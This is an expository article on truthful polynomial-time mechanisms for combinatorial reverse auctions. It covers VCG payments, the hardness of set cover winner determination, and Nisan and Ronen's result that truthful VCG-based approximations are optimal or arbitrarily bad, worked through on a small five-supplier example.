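# Truthful polynomial-time mechanisms for combinatorial reverse auctions and what they lose against the optimal allocation

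## Buying tasks from suppliers with private costs, and the VCG mechanism

In a combinatorial reverse auction, one buyer purchases several tasks at once from competing suppliers, and low bids win. A supplier may quote a single price for a bundle of tasks, which the buyer must then accept or reject as a whole. Freight is a standard example, and *Combinatorial Auctions for Electronic Business* (Narahari and Dayama) illustrates the format with a logistics auction involving Home Depot, the US hardware chain.

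Bundle bids matter because the cost of doing several tasks together often differs from the sum of their separate costs. A haulier who takes a load from one city to another has to bring the truck back anyway, so the return load costs that haulier much less than it would cost anyone else. If the buyer auctions the two loads separately, the haulier must bid on the outward trip without knowing who will get the return trip. A low bid may win only one of the loads and lose money, which Narahari and Dayama call the exposure problem, while a high bid may lead the buyer to pass over the cheapest arrangement. Letting the haulier bid a single price for both loads removes this risk.

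Only the supplier knows what its work costs, and it will report whatever cost earns it the most. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism chooses and pays suppliers so that each earns the most by reporting its true cost, which lets the buyer pick the cheapest set of suppliers. However, finding that set can take impractically long, and the buyer may pay well above the suppliers' costs. Researchers have therefore designed faster truthful mechanisms that settle for a somewhat more expensive set, and they measure how much more each mechanism's set costs than the cheapest one.

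### The model

*Truthful Mechanism Design for Multidimensional Covering Problems* (Minooei and Swamy, 2012) sets out the problem in a form that covers most of what follows. A buyer has a list of tasks that must all be done. Everyone knows which tasks each supplier can do, but each supplier's costs are private. Each supplier reports its costs (the bid), and the buyer uses the bids to choose suppliers and set their payments, following rules announced beforehand. These rules make up a *mechanism*. A supplier's profit is the payment minus the true cost of the work, and a supplier who gets no work has no cost and receives nothing.

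A mechanism is *truthful* if reporting the true cost gives each supplier at least as much profit as any other report, whatever the other suppliers report. A supplier therefore has no reason to estimate rivals' costs or to wonder whether they are honest or competent. Some of the procurement literature uses a weaker condition, Bayesian incentive compatibility, under which honesty is a supplier's best response if the others are honest too. *An Optimal Multi-Unit Combinatorial Procurement Auction with Single Minded Bidders* (2009) contrasts the two. Neither condition protects the buyer against suppliers who collude.

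Minooei and Swamy also want *individual rationality*, meaning that a supplier who reports honestly never takes a loss. Guaranteeing both this and truthfulness requires assuming that no supplier is indispensable, that is, the others can complete all the tasks if any one supplier is removed. Otherwise the buyer would have to cover the indispensable supplier's cost whatever it was, and that supplier could report any figure and collect it.

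The number of private costs a supplier has matters a lot. A *single-minded* supplier has one publicly known bundle and one private cost for it, so it can lie about only one number. A *multi-parameter* supplier has separate private costs for several tasks or bundles, and can overstate one and understate another. In Minooei and Swamy's example, the tasks are the links of a network, and a hired node covers every link that touches it. A supplier who owns one node has one private cost, and a supplier who owns five nodes has five. VCG handles both kinds of supplier with the same formula, but most of the faster mechanisms do not.

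### Choosing the winners is a covering problem

Economists usually judge an allocation by welfare, the sum of everybody's gains, including the buyer's. Payments cancel out of that sum because the suppliers receive what the buyer pays, so welfare equals the buyer's value for the finished tasks minus the suppliers' true costs. When the buyer must have every task, that value is the same for every feasible choice of suppliers, so maximising welfare means minimising *social cost*, the sum of the chosen suppliers' true costs. Minooei and Swamy encode this requirement by giving the buyer an infinite cost for any choice that leaves a task undone. The feasible choice with the lowest social cost is the *optimal allocation*.

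Computing the winners from the bids is called *winner determination*. Here it is the weighted set cover problem, which is to choose, from a collection of weighted sets, some whose union contains every element, at the lowest total weight. The elements are the tasks, the sets are the bundles on offer, and the weights are the prices bid. Let b(j) be the price in bid j, and let x(j) be 1 if the buyer accepts bid j and 0 if not. The buyer minimises the sum of b(j)·x(j), subject to the condition that for every task the x(j) of the bids containing it add up to at least 1.

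"At least 1" lets the buyer receive the same task in two winning bundles and ignore the duplicate. *An exact and two heuristic strategies for truthful bidding* (2014) points out for transport auctions that the best cover never costs more than the best partition, which includes each task exactly once. The covering form assumes that a duplicate does no harm.

Auctions that sell bundles have the opposite structure. Lehmann, Müller and Sandholm, in *The Winner Determination Problem*, model them as set packing, where no item may go to two bidders and the seller can keep some items. A buyer must get every task done, while a seller who chooses poorly only earns less. Partly for this reason, results about selling auctions rarely carry over unchanged to buying auctions.

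A small instance will serve from here on. There are four tasks, a, b, c and d, and five single-minded suppliers.

| Supplier | Bundle | True cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | a, b | 6 |
| Q | c, d | 6 |
| R | b, c | 5 |
| S | a | 4 |
| T | d | 4 |

The optimal allocation is P and Q, which together cover every task at a cost of 12. The only other allocation without a duplicated task is R, S and T, which costs 13. Every task appears in two bundles from different suppliers, so all the tasks can still be covered if any one supplier drops out.

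Buying a task twice doesn't lower the total cost here, but it could. If S dropped out and Q's cost rose to 10, the cheapest cover would be P, R and T, which buys task b twice and costs 15, while the exact partition (P and Q) would cost 16.

### What VCG pays

Suppose first that the buyer pays each winner's bid. If P expects everyone else to bid their costs, P has no reason to bid 6, because any bid below 7 still wins. Q can reason the same way. If both bid 6.90, their total is 13.80, and R, S and T, bidding their costs, win at 13. The buyer has then hired suppliers whose true cost is 13 when P and Q would have cost 12. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) makes the general point that under pay-as-bid a rational bidder overbids, and the allocation with the lowest total bid may not have the lowest social cost.

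Under VCG, the buyer chooses the allocation with the lowest total bid. Each winner then receives

payment to i = (lowest total cost without supplier i) − (the other winners' bids).

Put differently, a winner gets its own bid plus the amount by which its presence lowers the total cost. Losers get nothing.

In the instance, the buyer would choose P and Q. Without P, S must do task a and R must do task b. That leaves d, which T would do for 4 and Q for 6, so the buyer would use T and the lowest total cost would be 13. P receives this total minus Q's bid of 6, which is 7. By the same calculation, Q also receives 7. The buyer pays 14 for work that costs 12, and P and Q each make a profit of 1.

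With a single task, the formula pays the lowest bidder the second-lowest bid, because that is what the job would have cost without the winner. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* works through this case and the purchase of a path across a network where each link has a different owner. The owner of each link on the cheapest path receives the cost of the cheapest path that avoids that link, minus the costs of the other links on the chosen path.

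Lehmann and colleagues note that VCG can be run by solving winner determination once with all bidders and once more with each bidder removed in turn. Removing a loser does not change the optimal allocation, so only the winners need to be removed, and the instance above takes three runs. Each run is quick for a path in a network, but winner determination is NP-hard for set cover in general. *Combinatorial Procurement Auction in Social Networks* (2022) uses this to show that minimising social cost in a combinatorial reverse auction over a network of suppliers is also NP-hard.

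### Why honest bids are best

The proof takes a few lines. Fix a supplier i with true cost c for the work the buyer gives it. Let A be the lowest total cost the buyer could reach without i, and let B be the sum of the other winners' bids in the allocation that the buyer actually chooses. Then

profit of i = (A − B) − c = A − (B + c).

Supplier i's report cannot change A, which depends only on the other suppliers' bids. The quantity B + c is the total cost of the chosen allocation, with i counted at its true cost and everyone else at their bids. Since i's profit is A minus this total, i does best when the buyer picks the allocation that minimises B + c. The buyer does this when i reports its true cost, so no other report can give i a higher profit.

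(The formula covers losing too. If the buyer doesn't choose i, then c is zero and B equals A, so the profit is zero. And because doing without i is always one of the buyer's options, an honest supplier faces a B + c no greater than A, and never makes a loss.)

P cannot gain by misreporting its cost. If P reports 6.50, it still wins and still receives 7, because its bid is not used to calculate its payment. If P reports 7.50, the total for P and Q rises to 13.50, so R, S and T win and P loses its profit of 1. If P's true cost were 8, reporting 6 would win the job and bring in 7, a loss of 1 that a truthful bid would avoid.

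Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, state the identity behind this argument as a lemma, in terms of welfare rather than cost. A bidder's profit equals total welfare, computed from its own true valuation and the others' declared ones, plus a term it cannot influence. The lemma holds for any allocation algorithm. Only the last step of the proof, which shows that honesty leads to the best outcome, requires the algorithm to find the optimal allocation, so that step can fail with a fast approximation.

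The argument still holds when supplier i has more than one private cost. Suppose P buys T, so the firm has private costs of 6 for {a, b} and 4 for {d}. The optimal allocation is still P's bundle and Q's. But "without supplier i" now means without the whole firm, and the buyer's best alternative is Q, R and S, at 15. Subtracting Q's cost, the firm receives 15 − 6 = 9 for the same work that earned P 7. The buyer would gain nothing by treating P and T as separate bidders, because the firm could then have T quote 6, which would raise the cost of doing without P from 13 to 15 and bring in the same 9. Removing the whole firm at least takes away the reason to lie.

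### Where the mechanism came from

The VCG mechanism is named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, three economists who worked on different problems. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, considered a public agency that buys a commodity from a few large producers and wants their honest supply curves. For each successive unit, the agency pays a producer the price that would have prevailed had that producer stopped supplying at that point. A producer who overstates its costs then loses more in payment than it saves in production. Vickrey also proposed awarding sealed tenders to the best bidder at the price of the second-best bid, partly to save bidders the effort of guessing what their rivals would do.

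Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, devised charges for a public good in which part of each person's charge does not depend on their own report. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied a head office whose unit managers might send it false information, and found pay rules that make it in the managers' interest to report accurately.

Vickrey was already doubtful about the expense. The agency in his scheme pays out more than it takes in, and he thought it "highly doubtful" that anyone could justify carrying it out in full. He also saw that suppliers would have a reason to merge, as P and T do above. (Merging doesn't always pay. If P and Q merged, the buyer's best alternative would be R, S and T at 13, and the merged firm would get 13 where the separate ones got 14. P and Q complete each other's work, whereas T was part of the cheap replacement for P.)

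In this setting, no payment rule can keep bids honest and the allocation optimal while costing the buyer less than VCG. Holmstrom (1979) proved that when the possible preferences form a smoothly connected set, such as a convex one, only Groves' scheme achieves both. A supplier whose cost may be any non-negative number satisfies that condition. The buyer can still add to each payment an amount that doesn't depend on the supplier's own report, but if losers must receive nothing, that amount is zero. A buyer who wants to pay less must therefore relax either truthfulness or the guarantee of buying the cheapest set.

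### Two different losses

A mechanism can fall short in two ways, which the literature doesn't always distinguish. The *cost loss* is extra social cost: the chosen suppliers use more resources than the optimal allocation would. The *payment loss* is the extra money the buyer pays, the counterpart of the revenue a seller loses in an ordinary auction. VCG has no cost loss, but its payment loss can be large. *Frugality ratios and improved truthful mechanisms for vertex cover* observes that the total VCG payment may greatly exceed the true cost of the cheapest feasible set. The payment can even exceed the cost of the runner-up, as when P and Q receive 14 although R, S and T would have cost 13. *First-Price Path Auctions* traces the same effect in networks to the separate bonus that each winner on the path collects.

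A mechanism can choose an allocation with a higher social cost than VCG's and still pay less. Suppose the buyer ignores all bids and makes take-it-or-leave-it offers of 5 to R, 4 to S and 4 to T. This is truthful because the offers don't depend on the bids. All three suppliers only just accept, and the buyer pays 13. That is 1 less than under VCG, but the social cost is 1 higher. The buyer would need to know the costs to pick those offers, and slightly lower offers would leave tasks undone.

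A buyer who knows only the probability distributions of costs can make the same trade deliberately. *Prophet Inequalities for Cost Minimization* (2022) explains that, to minimise the expected payment for a single item, the buyer replaces each cost c with a "virtual cost" c + F(c)/f(c), where F(c) is the probability that the supplier's cost is at most c and f is the corresponding density. Suppose one supplier's cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, and another's between 4 and 14. Their virtual costs are 2c and 2c − 4. If their true costs are 5 and 6, their virtual costs are 10 and 8, so the buyer hires the second supplier, whose true cost is higher by 1. Faster computation would not remove this loss, because the buyer accepts it to limit what the stronger first supplier can earn on average.

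A percentage means little unless the reader knows what it measures. The payment loss also needs a benchmark. The true cost of the cheapest set, though the obvious choice, is not very realistic because suppliers generally earn something from their private information.

### The approximation ratio and the offline optimum

The usual measure of the loss in social cost is the *approximation ratio*. A mechanism has ratio ρ if, for every possible set of costs, the social cost of its allocation is at most ρ times the optimum. VCG has ratio 1. A rule that chose R, S and T in the instance above would have a ratio of at least 13/12, or about 1.08, and possibly far more, because the ratio depends on the worst possible input. The ratio does not describe typical inputs or take payments into account.

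A buyer may also deliberately choose a rule whose social cost exceeds the optimum. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026) studies a truthful rule that splits one job among n suppliers so that no single supplier holds all of it. The rule's social cost is at most 1 + (n/α)^(1/α) times the optimum, where the buyer sets the parameter α ≥ 1. With ten suppliers, the bound is 11 at α = 1 and 2 at α = 10.

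Minimising cost and maximising welfare have the same optimal solution, but an approximate solution can be close to optimal in welfare and further from it in cost. If the buyer values the four tasks at 100, then P and Q yield a welfare of 88 and R, S and T yield 87, so the second choice achieves 99% of the optimal welfare but costs 8% more. If the buyer's value is a million, the relative difference in welfare almost disappears, while the cost ratio is unchanged. Minooei and Swamy observe that a general technique from the welfare literature gives only an additive error bound for covering problems, which does not translate into a bound on the ratio. Approximation guarantees for selling auctions therefore have to be proved again for buying auctions, and often there is no such proof.

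Many papers call the optimal allocation the *offline optimum*, meaning the best choice when every cost is known and computing time is unlimited. The term best suits work on auctions where participants or goods arrive over time and the buyer or seller must decide before seeing the rest. Part of the gap between a mechanism for these auctions and the offline optimum comes from not knowing the future, and more computing power would not reduce that part.

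*Truthful Multi-Parameter Auctions with Online Supply* (2015) shows how large that part can be in a selling problem. Bidders state in advance what they would pay for two types of item. The first type is certain to arrive, the second may not, and the seller must allocate each item as it arrives. If the seller knew which items were coming, VCG would give the optimum. Without that knowledge, no deterministic, truthful and individually rational mechanism achieves any finite approximation ratio, even with unlimited computing. A greedy algorithm that assumes the bids are truthful still secures half of the optimal welfare, so the unbounded loss comes from combining truthfulness with unknown supply.

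Procurement has a similar gap when the buyer has a fixed budget. For the broad class of XOS valuations, in which a bundle's value is the largest of several simple sums, truthful mechanisms can come within a constant factor of the best result when all the suppliers are present at once. *Repeated Descent* (2026) proves that no such constant exists when the suppliers arrive one at a time in random order.

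## Proofs that exact VCG is hard to compute and that approximating inside it breaks truthfulness

VCG must find the optimal allocation once with all the bids and once for each winner with that winner's bids removed, so an auction with 300 winners requires 301 optimizations. Each is a weighted set cover problem, and no known algorithm solves set cover quickly on every input. Using a fast approximate algorithm with the same payment formula gives suppliers a reason to lie.

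### How hard the winners and the payments are to find

A buyer could try every combination of bids, but 100 bids make about 10^30 combinations. A better method keeps a list of the cheapest way found so far to cover each subset of the tasks, and updates it one bid at a time. With n bids and m tasks, this takes about n·2^m steps. An auction of 20 tasks with 1,000 bids needs about a billion steps, which a laptop can do. Both methods become too slow when there are many tasks as well as many bids.

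Set cover is one of the 21 problems that Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972 (Guruswami and Ren, 2026, *Almost Optimal FPT Inapproximability for k-SetCover*). NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and P is the class that a computer can solve from scratch in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. Karp's version of set cover asks whether some k of the sets cover everything. This is winner determination with equal prices, so the general problem, which allows different prices, is at least as hard. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the cheapest set of suppliers on every input. Almost all complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

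VCG payments can be hard to compute even when the winner is obvious. Take any set of bids and add a supplier Z who offers to do all the tasks for nothing. Z wins, and VCG pays Z the lowest total cost without Z, minus the bids of the other winners. There are no other winners, so Z receives the cost of the cheapest cover that the original bids allow, which would be 12 in the instance with P, Q, R, S and T. A polynomial-time algorithm for VCG payments could therefore be used to solve set cover in polynomial time.

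An approximate answer is much easier to compute. The *greedy* algorithm repeatedly accepts the bid with the lowest price per newly covered task until every task is covered. For a set of tasks U, the greedy cover costs at most 1 + ln|U| times the cheapest one, a bound of about 2.4 times for four tasks and 7.9 times for 1,000.

No fast algorithm is likely to do much better in the worst case. Guruswami and Ren trace how the assumption behind this result was weakened. In 1998 Uriel Feige showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − ε)·ln|U|, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1, unless every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm (with running time like n^(log n), slightly worse than polynomial). Later work by Dana Moshkovitz, and by Irit Dinur and David Steurer, established the same limit assuming only P ≠ NP. The limit applies even when the algorithm is given the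 true costs, so a truthful polynomial-time mechanism cannot beat it.

A buyer who expects to hire only a few suppliers could check every group of k suppliers out of n, but this takes roughly n^k steps, which is already a trillion for four suppliers out of 1,000. The buyer would prefer a running time of f(k) times a fixed power of n, where f can be any computable function. Guruswami and Ren prove that, if W[1] ≠ FPT, no algorithm with such a running time can guarantee a ratio of log n / log log n, where n is the number of bids. (OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the proof, and the two researchers checked it.) The assumption W[1] ≠ FPT means, in effect, that no algorithm with a running time of that form can decide whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another.

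### "Exponential" is a stronger claim, and its usual support has gone

P ≠ NP would imply that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, but it would not by itself imply that they need exponential time. For example, it would not rule out an algorithm that takes n^(log n) steps. With n = 1,000 and logarithms to base 2, that is about 10^30 steps, against 10^301 for 2^n.

Researchers who wanted to claim more usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses, each made of three variables or their negations joined by "or".

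ETH is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that disproves it, found by an AI model and backed by a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) solves 3-SAT in 2^o(n) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than n. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^O(n·log log n/√(log n)), up to a polynomial factor. Ignoring the constant hidden in the O, that exponent is about 0.71n when n is a million and still 0.36n when n is 10^100.

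The refutation of ETH doesn't affect the results that assume P ≠ NP. Set cover is still NP-hard, and the logarithmic limit on approximation stands. P versus NP is still open, as Fortnow noted in November in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). Some more specific results have lost their support. In September 2026, Guruswami and Ren proved, assuming ETH, that reaching the ratio log n / log log n takes more than f(k)·n^(o(k/log k)) steps. Because ETH is false, their theorem no longer establishes that bound, although the bound may still hold.

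The new algorithms do speed up one kind of procurement problem, at least on paper. Suppose each task appears in at most k bids, where k is a fixed number. The requirement that the buyer gets every task is then a list of clauses with at most k entries each. In the small instance it reads: (P or S) and (P or R) and (Q or R) and (Q or T). The algorithms handle clauses of any fixed length. When all prices are equal, the cost limit becomes a limit on the number of accepted bids, and encoding it adds only proportionally many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) accordingly lists vertex cover and k-Set Cover among the problems that now have subexponential algorithms. (Vertex cover is the case k = 2, as in Minooei and Swamy's network of nodes and links.)

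The gain disappears if the buyer also wants the chosen suppliers to form a connected network. According to the same paper, the natural way to write "connected" as clauses uses on the order of n·log n variables, and at that size the new bounds are no longer subexponential in n. There is also no general gain when a task can appear in any number of bids, because the clauses can then be of any length. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, note that satisfiability with clauses of unlimited length may still need close to 2^n steps, a conjecture the October results leave open. Fortnow adds that the algorithms give nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, and hauliers face a version of that problem when they plan their own routes.

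Most of the old lower bounds still hold in a slightly weaker form if we assume the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, as Brunner and colleagues propose. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because their exponent is smaller than n only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. For vertex cover with n vertices, ETH ruled out every running time of the form 2^o(n), and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^0.99). We can therefore still reasonably say that exact winner determination seems to need nearly exponential time in the worst case, as long as we name the hypothesis. It is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and is also unproven.

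The claimed refutation of ETH will make no practical difference to buyers. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the algorithm only does exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) analyzes a simpler algorithm in the body of the same preprint. When the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables, that algorithm's guaranteed running time is worse than 2^n until the input size passes 2^(10^9). Fortnow expects that no version will ever beat existing solvers.

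Those solvers often find exact optima for large inputs. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, which concern the worst input of each size and apply only as inputs grow. The results rule out a guarantee, made before the bids arrive, that the exact answer will come in time.

### Structures in which exact VCG is fast

The small instance is easy because its five suppliers form a line, not because it is small. Each task has exactly two bidders, so it can be drawn as a link between them, which gives the line S–P–R–Q–T. For every link, the buyer must accept at least one of the two suppliers it joins. An algorithm can find the cheapest choice by moving along the line and keeping two numbers for each supplier: the lowest cost of covering all the links so far with that supplier accepted, and the lowest cost with that supplier rejected.

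| Supplier | Price | Cheapest with this supplier | Cheapest without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| P | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| R | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Q | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| T | 4 | 13 | 12 |

The optimum is 12, the smaller number in the last row. A million suppliers in a line would need a table with a million rows, and the same method works when the links form a tree. A buyer whose suppliers are linked in either way can run VCG exactly, without approximating.

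*Matroids* are a broader class. A matroid specifies which sets of items count as "independent", such that any subset of an independent set is independent, and a smaller independent set can always be extended with some item from a larger one. The standard example is a network in which a set of links is independent if it contains no loop. Suppose a buyer wants to connect three towns, and three firms offer one link each: X–Y for 3, Y–Z for 4 and X–Z for 6. A greedy rule takes the cheapest links first and skips any that would close a loop, so it buys X–Y and Y–Z for a total of 7. This rule finds the exact optimum in every matroid. The VCG payments are also easy to compute, because each winner receives the price of the cheapest link that could replace its own. Here both winners receive 6.

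*Polymatroids* extend this to quantities, with limits on how much each group of suppliers can deliver together. The limits must have diminishing returns, meaning that adding a supplier to a group never raises the limit by more than adding it to part of that group. Suppose a buyer needs 15 units of electricity. Plants A, B and C can each produce 8, at unit costs of 2, 3 and 5, but A and B share a cable that carries only 10. Buying from the cheapest plant first gives 8 units from A, 2 from B and 5 from C, at the minimum cost of 47. Without A, the buyer would take 8 units from B and 7 from C and pay 59. B and C account for 31 of the original 47, so A receives 59 − 31 = 28 for power that costs it 16.

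Set cover in general has no such structure. If the buyer first accepts the bid that looks cheapest, they may have to pay a lot to cover the remaining items, as in the small instance.

### Greedy selection with VCG payments

The prices per task are 2.50 for R, 3 for P and Q, and 4 for S and T. The greedy algorithm takes R first, which covers b and c and leaves a and d. P and Q would each cover only one of the remaining tasks for 6, while S and T would each cover one for 4. The algorithm therefore accepts R, S and T at a total cost of 13, while the optimum is 12.

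If the mechanism now pays winners by the VCG formula but uses the greedy algorithm to compute every allocation, R loses money by bidding truthfully. Without R, greedy picks P and Q at 12. R's payment is 12 minus the combined bids of S and T, which are 8, so R receives 4 against a cost of 5. If R bids 7 instead, its price per task rises to 3.50, greedy picks P and Q, and R breaks even. R therefore does better by overstating its cost.

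| | R bids its cost, 5 | R bids 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winners | R, S, T | P, Q |
| Social cost | 13 | 12 |
| R's profit | −1 | 0 |
| Buyer's payments | 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 | 11 + 11 = 22 |

R's lie brings the social cost down to the optimum. Nisan and Ronen prove that a supplier's profit in a VCG-based mechanism equals an amount it can't influence minus the total cost of the chosen allocation, with the supplier itself counted at its true cost. So a supplier gains from a lie only if the lie leads the algorithm to a cheaper allocation. Changing the amount that R can't influence wouldn't remove its incentive to lie, because R would still be better off by 1 when the total falls from 13 to 12.

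The buyer doesn't share in the gain. Without P, and with R bidding 7, greedy covers the tasks with Q, S and R for a total of 17, so P receives 17 − 6 = 11, and Q gets the same by symmetry. The buyer pays 22 for work that costs 12, partly because a losing bidder inflated its price.

Bidding 7 is not always better for R. If P's cost were 9 instead of 6, R would earn 6 by bidding honestly and 4 by bidding 7. R has to guess its rivals' costs to know which bid is better, and truthful mechanisms are designed to make that guessing unnecessary. Nisan and Ronen give a simpler example in which a mechanism sells one item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest price. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three are honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million, so Alice would do better to bid just below Bob, after which Bob would want to bid below Alice.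 No bid is best whatever the others do, and even Carol could end up with the item.

Greedy selection with VCG payments is not truthful, but the same selection rule is truthful for single-minded suppliers when each winner receives its critical payment instead.

### Truthful VCG-based mechanisms are optimal or arbitrarily bad

Nisan and Ronen proved that, for buying problems, any approximation algorithm that stays truthful with VCG payments is arbitrarily far from optimal on some inputs. Their theorem covers *cost minimisation allocation problems*, in which a supplier's costs can be arbitrarily high, its cost depends only on its own work, and raising the price of everything outside one allocation without limit also raises the cost of every other allocation without limit. Winner determination qualifies if all costs are positive and the buyer never hires a supplier it could drop, because every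 cover other than a given one then includes at least one supplier outside it.

**Theorem.** If a VCG-based mechanism for such a problem is truthful, its algorithm either always finds the optimal allocation or, for some costs, picks an allocation whose total cost is arbitrarily far above the minimum.

Let K be the allocation algorithm, and suppose the mechanism is truthful but K is not always optimal. Then for some list of costs, K picks an allocation X that costs strictly more than the cheapest allocation, O. By the profit identity, truthfulness means that no supplier can change its report to make K pick an allocation with a lower total cost, measured with that supplier's true costs and everyone else's bids.

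Suppose we raise the first supplier's price to some huge number M for any work that O doesn't give it, and leave its other prices unchanged. O is still the cheapest allocation, because its cost is the same and no other allocation has become cheaper.

K's choice still costs strictly more than O. Suppose instead that K picked an allocation Y that costs no more than O. At the first supplier's original costs, Y would cost no more than at the raised ones, so it would still cost no more than O, and therefore less than X. A supplier with the original costs could then report the raised ones and move K from X to Y, a gain that truthfulness rules out.

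Now do the same to the second supplier, starting from the prices just reached, then to the third, and so on through the list. The argument is the same each time, and after each round K is still choosing something dearer than O. At the end, everything outside O has the price M, and O costs what it did at the start. K's allocation includes at least one item at price M. Since M could have been any number, the cost of K's choice has no limit, while the optimum stays fixed. ∎

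When R's price goes up, greedy sensibly drops R and picks P and Q, and that response is what made R's lie profitable. A truthful VCG-based mechanism that started with R, S and T would have to keep that allocation however overpriced it became. The theorem also implies, without any example, that greedy with VCG payments can't be truthful, because on four tasks greedy never costs more than about 2.4 times the optimum and isn't always optimal.

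Nisan and Ronen call an algorithm *degenerate* if it can be arbitrarily far from optimal in this way while the number of suppliers stays fixed. That is much worse than greedy's loss, which grows only logarithmically with the number of tasks. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is optimal on every input of an NP-hard problem, so every truthful VCG-based mechanism that runs in polynomial time is degenerate. The theorem doesn't show how often the bad inputs come up, and Nisan and Ronen allow that a degenerate algorithm might do well by some measure other than the worst case.

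Nisan and Ronen extend the theorem to *affine* versions of VCG, which give suppliers different weights in the total or add a fixed handicap to some allocations. This seriously restricts a buyer who faces multi-parameter suppliers, because VCG and its affine versions were then the only known general method for making such suppliers honest. In response, Nisan and Ronen proposed the second-chance mechanism, which gives up strict truthfulness and lets suppliers suggest better inputs to the algorithm.

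### Restricting the range works for selling and fails for buying

A fast algorithm is compatible with VCG payments if it always picks the best allocation from a subset fixed in advance, one small or simple enough to search exactly. Such an algorithm is *maximal in range*. Nisan and Ronen show that it is truthful with VCG payments because the result is VCG for a problem with fewer allowed outcomes. They also prove something close to the converse for selling, that a truthful VCG-based combinatorial auction has to be maximal in range on almost all inputs. Any such auction that isn't optimal also behaves strangely in some cases, for example by withholding an item from the only bidder who wants it.

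A seller who considers only a restricted range of allocations can still guarantee a fraction of the optimal welfare. For example, if a seller with n bidders only considers giving all the items to one of them, the welfare is at least 1/n of the optimum. This is because some bidder accounts for at least 1/n of the total welfare in the optimal allocation, and that bidder values the full set of items at least as highly as its share of them. A better-chosen range can do better.

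A range that omits even one minimal cover, meaning a cover from which no supplier can be dropped, gives the buyer no approximation guarantee. Let C be the omitted cover, and suppose every supplier in C has cost 0 and every other supplier has cost 1. The optimum is 0. Every allocation in the range covers all the tasks without being C itself, so it includes at least one supplier from outside C and costs at least 1, which makes the approximation ratio infinite. If the suppliers in C cost 0.001 instead of 0, the ratio is finite but still at least 1000/|C|. To avoid this, the range must include every minimal cover, and finding the cheapest allocation in such a range is the winner determination problem again.

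A seller who gives every item to a single bidder can guarantee a fraction of the optimal value, because extra items never make a bidder worse off. A buyer who hires one supplier for every task has no similar guarantee, because that supplier's cost can be arbitrarily higher than the total cost of using the cheapest specialist for each task. Approximation results for selling auctions that restrict the range of allocations therefore do not carry over to reverse auctions.

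### What a cap on bids changes

The proof raises prices without limit, but real suppliers' costs are bounded. A buyer normally announces a reserve price, a cap above which it won't consider a bid, and suppliers with higher costs stay away. With a cap of 10 per bid, the raising argument has to stop at M = 10. At first sight this makes the theorem weak, because if O costs 12, the argument shows only that K might choose something that costs 13.

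But the same reasoning also applies when a supplier's cost falls, a step that Nisan and Ronen's proof doesn't need. Suppose again that K picks X although the cheapest allocation, O, costs less, and that the cost of one supplier in O then falls from, say, 6 to 0.01. The cost of O falls by 5.99 and no other allocation's cost falls by more, so O is still the cheapest. If K now found an allocation Y that costs no more than O, then Y would also cost no more than O at the original costs, because restoring the supplier's cost adds 5.99 to O and at most 5.99 to Y. The supplier could then have gained by bidding 0.01 instead of 6, which truthfulness rules out. So K still misses the optimum as the costs of the suppliers in O fall to 0.01 one by one and the costs of all other suppliers rise to the cap.

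In the small instance, with O equal to P and Q, K chooses an allocation with at least one supplier that costs 10, while the optimum costs 0.02, so the ratio is at least 500. The ratio has no upper limit, since the 0.01 could be any smaller positive number.

A cap does bound the extra cost in money, because no allocation can cost more than 10 times the number of suppliers in it. A buyer with a fixed budget may care more about that than about a ratio. Bounding the ratio as well requires a minimum cost. If every cost lies between 1 and 10, a truthful VCG-based mechanism that misses P and Q at some point must still, at some costs, choose suppliers costing at least 10 when suppliers costing 2 would do. If every cost lies between 5 and 10, the theorem is much weaker. A buyer who ignored the bids and always hired R, S and T would choose suppliers costing at most 30, while any cover costs at least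 10, so the worst ratio would be 3.

So the result matters most where costs are very uneven and some suppliers can do the work for almost nothing. For selling auctions, Nisan and Ronen left open whether their characterisation still holds when valuations have an upper bound.

### Small errors in large totals

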